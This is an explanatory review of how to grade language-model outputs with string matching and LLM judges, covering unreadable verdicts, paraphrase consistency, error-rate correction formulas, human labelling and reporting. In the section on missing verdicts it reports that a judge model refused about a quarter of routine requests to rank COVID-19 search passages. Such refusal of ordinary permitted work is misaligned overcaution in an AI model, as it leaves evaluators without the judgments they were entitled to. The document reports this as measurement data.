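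How often a judge's reply is unreadable depends heavily on the setup. Berriche and colleagues re-parsed 486,620 replies from their judge and found valid JSON in at least 99.99% of them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of one judge's free-text replies were unreadable, compared with about 0% of another's. With structured output, which constrains the reply to a fixed layout, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. An evaluator can therefore get readable verdicts without finding a model that follows format instructions steadily, so the inference loses much of its practical value.

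A verdict forced into the right place may not be the judge's real conclusion. Some evaluators save time by reading the verdict from the judge's first token (the first word or piece of a word) instead of letting it write a full reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) reports that the first token wasn't a verdict for up to 49% of pairs. When it did look like one, it differed from the judge's final conclusion in up to 5.5% of cases. Changing two characters in the requested answer format shifted compliance by 17 points.

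A judge's reply can also pass a format check and still have empty fields or contradict itself. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), some judges returned valid JSON with empty fields. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned on one safety benchmark, so the study replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5 for that benchmark.

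### What to do with a missing verdict

The 25-judge benchmark discussed above, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), shows how much missing verdicts can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to choose the more relevant of two passages for searches about COVID-19. In 1,000 calls, it gave 583 readable verdicts, 249 refusals (the paper's table gives the refusal rate as 24.7%) and 168 replies that the program couldn't parse. The unparseable replies were 22.4% of the calls that it didn't refuse. An evaluator who counted both refusals and unparseable replies as format failures would report a failure rate of 41.7%, although more than half of those failures were refusals to judge medical material. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same requests.

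Suppose an evaluator gives a judge 100 items under two wordings of its instruction. For 60 items, both verdicts can be parsed, and 54 of these pairs match. For 20 items, at least one reply can't be parsed. For the other 20, the judge refuses at least once, and it refuses both times for 15 of them. The judge's paraphrase agreement depends on how the evaluator counts the unparseable replies and refusals.

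| Treatment of missing verdicts | Calculation | Paraphrase agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a missing verdict | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| Count unparseable replies as disagreement, drop refusals | 54 / 80 | 68% |
| Count both as disagreement | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Count unparseable replies as disagreement, two refusals as agreement | (54 + 15) / 100 | 69% |

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the treatment in the second row, reasoning that an unparseable reply is still a completed judgment but a refusal is not. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also counts unparsed answers against consistency. The treatment in the last row is flawed because a judge that refused everything would score 100%.

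Dropping refusals can also distort measured agreement, because the wording of the instruction can affect whether the judge refuses, and the remaining items may be easier to judge. To account for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated that Sonnet's paraphrase agreement on this task could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what Sonnet would have decided in the 130 pairs affected by refusals.

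The share of Sonnet's replies that couldn't be parsed also depended on the wording, at 32.7% on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. Two of the five instructions ask for "A or B" without "only" or "must", which may have left Sonnet freer to write something else. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement came from replies the program couldn't read, and they exclude this result from their comparisons of judges. Here, format compliance did affect measured consistency, as the inference predicts, but mostly by changing how many verdicts the program could read.

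### Readable verdicts can still change

A judge can follow format instructions reliably and still change its verdicts when the prompt is reworded. On the coherence task in *JudgeSense*, no judge had more than 0.8% unparseable replies, yet rewording lowered agreement more than on any other task. Llama 3.1 8B always gave a parseable rating on this task, but it changed about a third of its ratings when the wording changed.

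The reverse happened in Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment with news items, where two paraphrases broke most of Qwen2.5's JSON but hardly changed the categories it chose. Sorting items into fixed categories is similar to judging, so this is good evidence that a model's decisions can be steady even when its format is not.

Stricter format instructions don't reliably help either. Subasic and colleagues coded 50 judge instructions on a four-level scale of how strictly they demanded a format. Kappa rose by 0.076 with each step up the scale, but this shrank to 0.031 and was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for other features of the wording. The rise was only 0.005 in the one set of instructions written to span these levels. The analysis measured agreement between different judge models given the same instruction, so it is only indirect evidence about whether one judge gives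 the same verdict when the wording changes.

### Same verdict, different reasons

A judge that always gives the same verdict may still carry out its instruction differently from one run to the next. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check whether 320 pieces of workplace writing followed their instructions. Some checks were objective, such as a word limit, and others were subjective, such as whether the tone was motivating. Each judge made every check 90 times at temperature zero and gave a short justification with each verdict.

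The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. Shergadwala measured how stable the reasons were by grouping similar justifications and taking the share of runs in the largest group.

| Check | Stability of the reasons |
|---|---|
| Performance review has at most 200 words | 19.4% |
| Career statement meets its word limit | 29.8% |
| Career vision is action-oriented | 35.2% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | 83.3% |
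| Career statement names at least two listed skills | 92.3% |

When checking word limits, the judges mostly gave different counts on different runs. Shergadwala concludes that they were inventing evidence to support a verdict. That may be true, but rough estimates could also produce stable verdicts. If a text has 150 words and the limit is 200, a judge that estimates 140 on one run and 160 on the next will correctly pass it both times. Its counting errors would matter only near the limit. The measure is also strict, since it treats counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons.

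The study repeated identical requests, so it can't show what rewording them would do. It also measured the stability of the verdicts but not their accuracy. It does show that a judge can reach 99% agreement without doing the counting that the instruction calls for. IFEval++ has a similar word limit, but uses a program to count the words.

### Steadiness may belong to the task

The inference also holds only if a model that is steady on one task is steady on others. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that steadiness depends mostly on how well the model does the particular task. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six classification datasets, using 24 configurations that varied the temperature and the prompt's wording, worked examples and amount of noise. They counted a model as robust on an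 example only if all 24 answers matched.

Across combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, every model scored between 95% and 97% and was robust on 81–94% of examples. If their errors had been independent, models with the same accuracy would have been robust on only 33–54%.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because on questions with one correct answer, disagreement can't exceed the sum of the error rates. A judge that is right 96% of the time under each of two wordings can disagree with itself on at most 8% of items, but this bound sets no limit for a judge that is right only 45% of the time. The datasets also ranged from very easy to very hard, which makes a strong overall correlation likely, so the correlation is weaker evidence of how two models compare on the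 same task. Models with similar accuracy on a task can differ a lot in robustness. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

The *JudgeSense* results partly fit this account. Coherence was the least stable task and the one where judges were least accurate. The best judge matched the human rating only 45.2% of the time, while a program that always answered "4" would have matched it 34.8% of the time. But the five-point scale explains much of that instability, and the other tasks don't fully follow the pattern. The best judge was more accurate on factuality (96.0%) than on relevance (89.9%), yet rewording the prompt reduced agreement more on factuality.

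Dong and colleagues' training experiment also suggests that steadiness is fairly specific to the kind of prompts a model is trained on. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on prompts closely related to IFEval++, its reliable@10 rose steadily to above 45%. Training on general instructions slightly lowered it.

Accuracy as a judge doesn't transfer well between tasks either. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among 21 could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Scores from LLaMA-3-8B, the more self-consistent of Tiwari's two judges, correlated with human scores at 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics. If a model's accuracy in judging facts predicts so little about its accuracy in judging mathematics, its ability to keep to a word limit is unlikely to predict much about either.

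A weaker version of the inference may still hold, because more capable models tend to do better at many tasks and so may be steadier at both following instructions and judging. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) examines a related idea, that models which write better answers also rank higher as judges. That idea is about skill, so it could hold even if every model changed its verdicts when the prompt was reworded.

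### The same models in both tests

No published study seems to have tested the same models on both how consistently they follow instructions and how consistently they judge when the instructions are reworded. *SLMJury* comes close by reporting an instruction-following rate beside each judge's accuracy, but that rate only measures how often the program could read the verdict, not consistency across wordings.

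IFEval++ and *JudgeSense* share a few models, which allows a rough comparison. In IFEval++, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest reliable@10 of the 26 open models, and Qwen3 14B scored higher than Qwen3 32B. The table shows how often each model kept its verdict under a second wording in *JudgeSense*. The figure in brackets is the drop relative to repeating the same request.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
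|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 95.2% (4.8 points) | 88.8% (4.2) | 95.2% (4.4) |
| Coherence | 77.2% (22.0) | 57.6% (repeat agreement too low) | 70.4% (27.2) |
| Relevance | 89.0% (4.6) | 93.2% (0.4) | 95.2% (3.6) |
| Preference | 96.5% (1.5) | 86.9% (5.0) | 95.4% (2.7) |

Llama, the steadiest instruction-follower of the three, lost the most agreement on factuality and relevance but the least on preference. Qwen3 14B followed altered instructions more steadily than Qwen3 32B, yet it changed its verdict more often on all four tasks.

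Three models are far too few to rule out a correlation, and the two studies ran them under different settings. Dong and colleagues left reasoning mode on for models that have one, while Bellibatlu and colleagues turned it off where they could. The Qwen3 models may therefore have reasoned before answering in the first study but not in the second.

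## How should a grader be chosen, checked and reported?

String matching suits answers that can take only a few forms, and an LLM judge suits the rest. The evaluator needs to check either grader against a sample of outputs that people have labelled, and to repeat the check on a new sample whenever the wording of the task prompt changes, because error rates measured under one wording can be badly wrong for another.

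| Kind of answer | Where to start | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One of a fixed set, such as an option letter | Extract the letter and compare it | Unparseable replies, and a sample of accepted ones |
| Mathematical | Symbolic checker | Rejected answers |
| Free text with a reference answer | LLM judge that sees the reference | The references, and a sample of accepted answers |
| Open-ended quality | LLM judge with a rubric | A sample from across the range of scores |

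A small trained grader, like the one from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, can grade free text if a large judge is too expensive. Grading refusals requires a judge or a trained classifier, along with a count of how often it assigns each label.

Option letters are the easiest answers to extract, provided every wording of the prompt asks for a letter. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested ten models that accept images on 61 types of prompt, from misspelt instructions to threats of a penalty. They checked the extracted letters for two models on one benchmark and found 99.7% correct for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. An average over all the prompts can still hide one whose replies are often misread. If the check covered all 61 prompts evenly and GPT-4o's errors all came from one of them, the program would have misread 43% of the replies to that prompt.

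### Rules first, then a judge

A combined pipeline uses rules to grade the outputs they can parse and sends the rest to a judge. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their chat interfaces with the same models reached through an API, the connection that software uses. For BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, a program checks the reply against six patterns in turn. If none matches, GPT-4o-mini returns the letter of the chosen option, or "NONE". The program then compares the letter with the reference answer. Because GPT-4o-mini only identifies the choice, it has less room to be lenient than a judge that decides whether an answer is correct.

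For the other multiple-choice benchmarks, Wang and colleagues reversed the order. They ran GPT-4o-mini on every reply and used the patterns when it found no answer.

Running the rules before the judge causes different errors from running the judge first. If the rules run first, a reply they parse incorrectly never reaches the judge. For example, the first BBQ pattern looks for a bold letter followed by a full stop, so it could extract A from a reply that listed all the options in that style before choosing C. If the judge runs first, the rules handle replies in which the judge found no choice, and they may extract one that isn't there. One fallback pattern takes the first letter after "the answer is", so on its own it would extract D from "The answer is debatable".

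One of the researchers checked 1,280 items by hand and found 17 mistakes. The items were 1,180 replies that the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable and 100 randomly chosen free-text answers. TruthfulQA had the most mistakes, 10 in 253. The pipeline marked only about a tenth of TruthfulQA replies wrong, so such mistakes probably affected about 0.4% of all TruthfulQA replies. The check is good evidence that false negatives were rare, but it leaves false positives almost unchecked, because nobody reviewed the multiple-choice replies that the pipeline had marked correct.

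Wang and colleagues dropped unreadable replies from the scores. Only 71 of 102,048 replies were dropped, but they were unevenly spread. On BBQ, GPT 5.3 scored 93.9% in the chat interface and 91.5% through the API, with 2.0% of the interface replies and 0.7% of the API replies dropped. Counting the dropped replies as wrong would have lowered the scores to about 92.0% and 90.9%, roughly halving the gap.

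A combined pipeline makes scores much less dependent on layout, but its error rates still depend on the prompt's wording. Suppose the rules pass 98% of the correct answers they can parse and no wrong ones, while the judge, which grades the rest, passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a paraphrase lowers the share of parseable replies from 95% to 60%, the share of correct answers that the pipeline passes only falls from 98% to 97%. But the share of wrong answers that it passes rises from 0.5% to 4%, because the judge now grades more of them.

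### Correcting a measured score

If an evaluator knows a grader's error rates, some algebra can remove their effect on the average score, though not on individual verdicts. The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. With it, the earlier formula for measured accuracy becomes:

measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

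measured rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

and therefore:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If an LLM judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a measured pass rate of 60% corrects to an accuracy of (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The denominator is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

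The correction works only with error rates that fit the outputs. In the earlier example of a paraphrase that changed only the layout, string matching passed 95% of correct answers under the original wording and 60% under the paraphrase, and it never passed a wrong one. The measured score under the paraphrase was 48%. It corrects to:

with the original wording's rate: 0.48 / 0.95 = 0.51

with the paraphrase's own rate: 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

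The second figure is the true one. Correcting with the old rate recovers only about 3 of the 32 missing points, and a reader may trust the result more than the raw score because it has been corrected.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled outputs. Their reason is that evaluators usually use the same judge and prompting strategy for both. Rewording the task prompt can make this assumption false even when the judge and its instruction stay fixed, because it changes the outputs that the judge grades.

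Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can put the less accurate model ahead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3).

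The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of rates couldn't fit both. Fiedler varied the tested model, not the prompt, but the same algebra applies when the prompt changes. In the paraphrase example, J falls from 0.95 to 0.60, slightly more than the difference between Qwen and Gemma.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. When J is close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number and magnifies every sampling error.

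Prediction-powered inference is an alternative. Its simplest form takes the grader's average score on all outputs and adds the average of human label minus grader verdict on a labelled sample. It also needs fresh labels when the prompt is paraphrased. In the example, people would pass 80% of outputs under the original wording and string matching would pass 76%, so reusing those labels would add 4 points to the paraphrase's 48% and give 52%.

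The simple version also assumes that the tested model is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this version is biased if accuracy differs, while the correction formula remains unbiased as long as the error rates stay the same. However, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered methods give more precise estimates.

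### How many human labels are enough?

A corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator has graded a limited number of outputs and has estimated the error rates from even fewer. Let m be the measured rate, t the corrected rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. If the score comes from n graded outputs, and people have labelled n₁ other outputs as correct and n₀ as wrong, then:

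variance of the corrected rate = [m(1 − m)/n + t² × T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/n₀] / (T − F)²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, their intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

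The next table applies this formula to the string-matching example, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labelled ones from the same prompt wording. It compares the resulting estimate with the average of the 200 human labels, and with a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
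| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Correction formula | ±4.0 points | ±11.4 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points | ±5.0 points |

Under the paraphrase, the correction formula is only half as precise as the human labels it depends on. An evaluator would do better to ignore the string matcher and report the average human label, or to fix the extraction rule. The weighted method is the safest choice here because it relies more on the human labels as the grader gets worse. Fiedler found that it worked best of the methods he compared, although in the biology test it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

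Even a fairly accurate judge may not reduce the human labelling needed. Lee and colleagues' condition implies that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction formula can improve on using the human labels alone, however many outputs the judge grades. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the formula helps only if the tested model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and none met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

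Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the measured score of 30% corrects to zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With a measured score of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide for the same labels, even with unlimited graded outputs.

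The labels help most when they cover the kind of output that causes the uncertainty. This means correct outputs for a string matcher that almost never passes wrong answers, and usually wrong outputs for a lenient judge, especially when the measured score is low. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten correct and ten wrong outputs first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

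### Rubrics and scales for open-ended answers

For open-ended answers, the evaluator also has to decide how elaborate the judge's instruction should be. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of using an LLM to score answers against a rubric, but did not test string matching.

The simplest of the five methods was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a score. In the second, an LLM rewrote the rubric in more detail. The third checked listed items one at a time, and the fourth split the rubric into weighted criteria. The fifth used DSPy to tune the prompt automatically on artificial examples.

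Dev and colleagues ran these methods on five models and compared the scores with experts' scores on four benchmarks. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the scoring range.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Grading in parts | Rewritten rubric | Automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
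| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Ordering DNA through software | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or close to best on every benchmark, but smaller models sometimes did better with a list of items. On the biology questions, the list cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

RAND's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric on these models with the same rubric on weaker ones. It therefore mostly measures the advantage of a better model and isn't evidence for simpler methods. The table's comparison between methods is the relevant one, but some of its largest gaps may come from individual bad prompts. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, four of the five models had almost the same error, between 43.6% and 43.7%. They may all have given nearly the same score to every reply.

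GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also did at least as well as people without expertise. Its error was 3 points lower than three administrative assistants' on essays and 1.5 points lower than three research assistants' on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with the model cost less than a thousandth as much. The study compared the model with only three people per task and did not test reasoning models.

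The choice of scale has a smaller effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The paper measured agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and lower when one set is consistently higher than the other.

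| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended replies (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale overall, though not for every task. Its lead over the 0–100 scale was small, and each task had only 25 items. Agreement also varied far more between tasks than between scales, so a good scale won't make a judge reliable on a task it grades badly.

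The weak result for the 0–10 scale may come partly from the human raters, who agreed with one another slightly less on that scale than on the others, while the LLMs agreed slightly more. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the effect of the range, not the number of available scores. It therefore doesn't show whether five whole-number scores are better than ten.

A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the evaluator should keep whichever scale the human labels use. Changing the scale also rewords the judge's instruction. Li and colleagues had LLMs score on three scales, then converted the scores to a common range. Each LLM's agreement with itself across the scales averaged 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for open-ended replies. Averaging scores over several wordings of the instruction, as Subasic and colleagues did, may help more than searching for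 the best scale.

### What an evaluation should disclose

Published descriptions often leave out details that determine the score. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings, such as the extraction rule and the output limit, in the documentation of each of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. An evaluation that uses either grader should disclose at least the following:

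- **The extraction and comparison rules, as runnable code.** On RedSage-Bench, one model scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the reference and 80.0% when only the beginning did. The benchmark reports both scores without naming either as the main one.
- **The parse-failure rate for each prompt, and how unparseable replies count.** On one task, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's own script leaves out unreadable replies and gives a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. With a common prompt and a better extraction method, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.
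- **The judge's exact model version, full instruction, scale and settings.** The instruction includes any rubric or worked examples, and the settings include the temperature and the treatment of missing verdicts.
- **The judge's repeat agreement.** This is the baseline for any comparison between wordings.
- **A human-labelled sample from every wording of the task prompt.** The evaluator should give its size, how they chose it, and the grader's true and false positive rates with confidence intervals.

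Youden's J alone is not enough to correct a grader's score, because graders with the same J can have different error rates. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same J as one that passes 95% and 15%, but correcting the second grader's score with the first one's rates gives a result about 6 percentage points too high. Fiedler advises evaluators to report both rates for each model and, if J is low or differs between models, to make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. The same advice applies to different wordings of a prompt.

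Evaluators should also keep the raw outputs so that others can grade them again without rerunning the model. Reading a few can expose mistakes that no correction formula would fix. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the output limit was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed and the grading program found answer letters in the error messages. With a higher limit, the model scored 81.4%.

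A small labelled sample for each prompt wording can be enough to check whether the old error rates still apply. If string matching passes 24 of 40 correct outputs under a paraphrase, the 95% interval for its true positive rate is roughly 45% to 75%. That interval is too wide for a good correction, but it rules out the 95% rate measured under the original wording.
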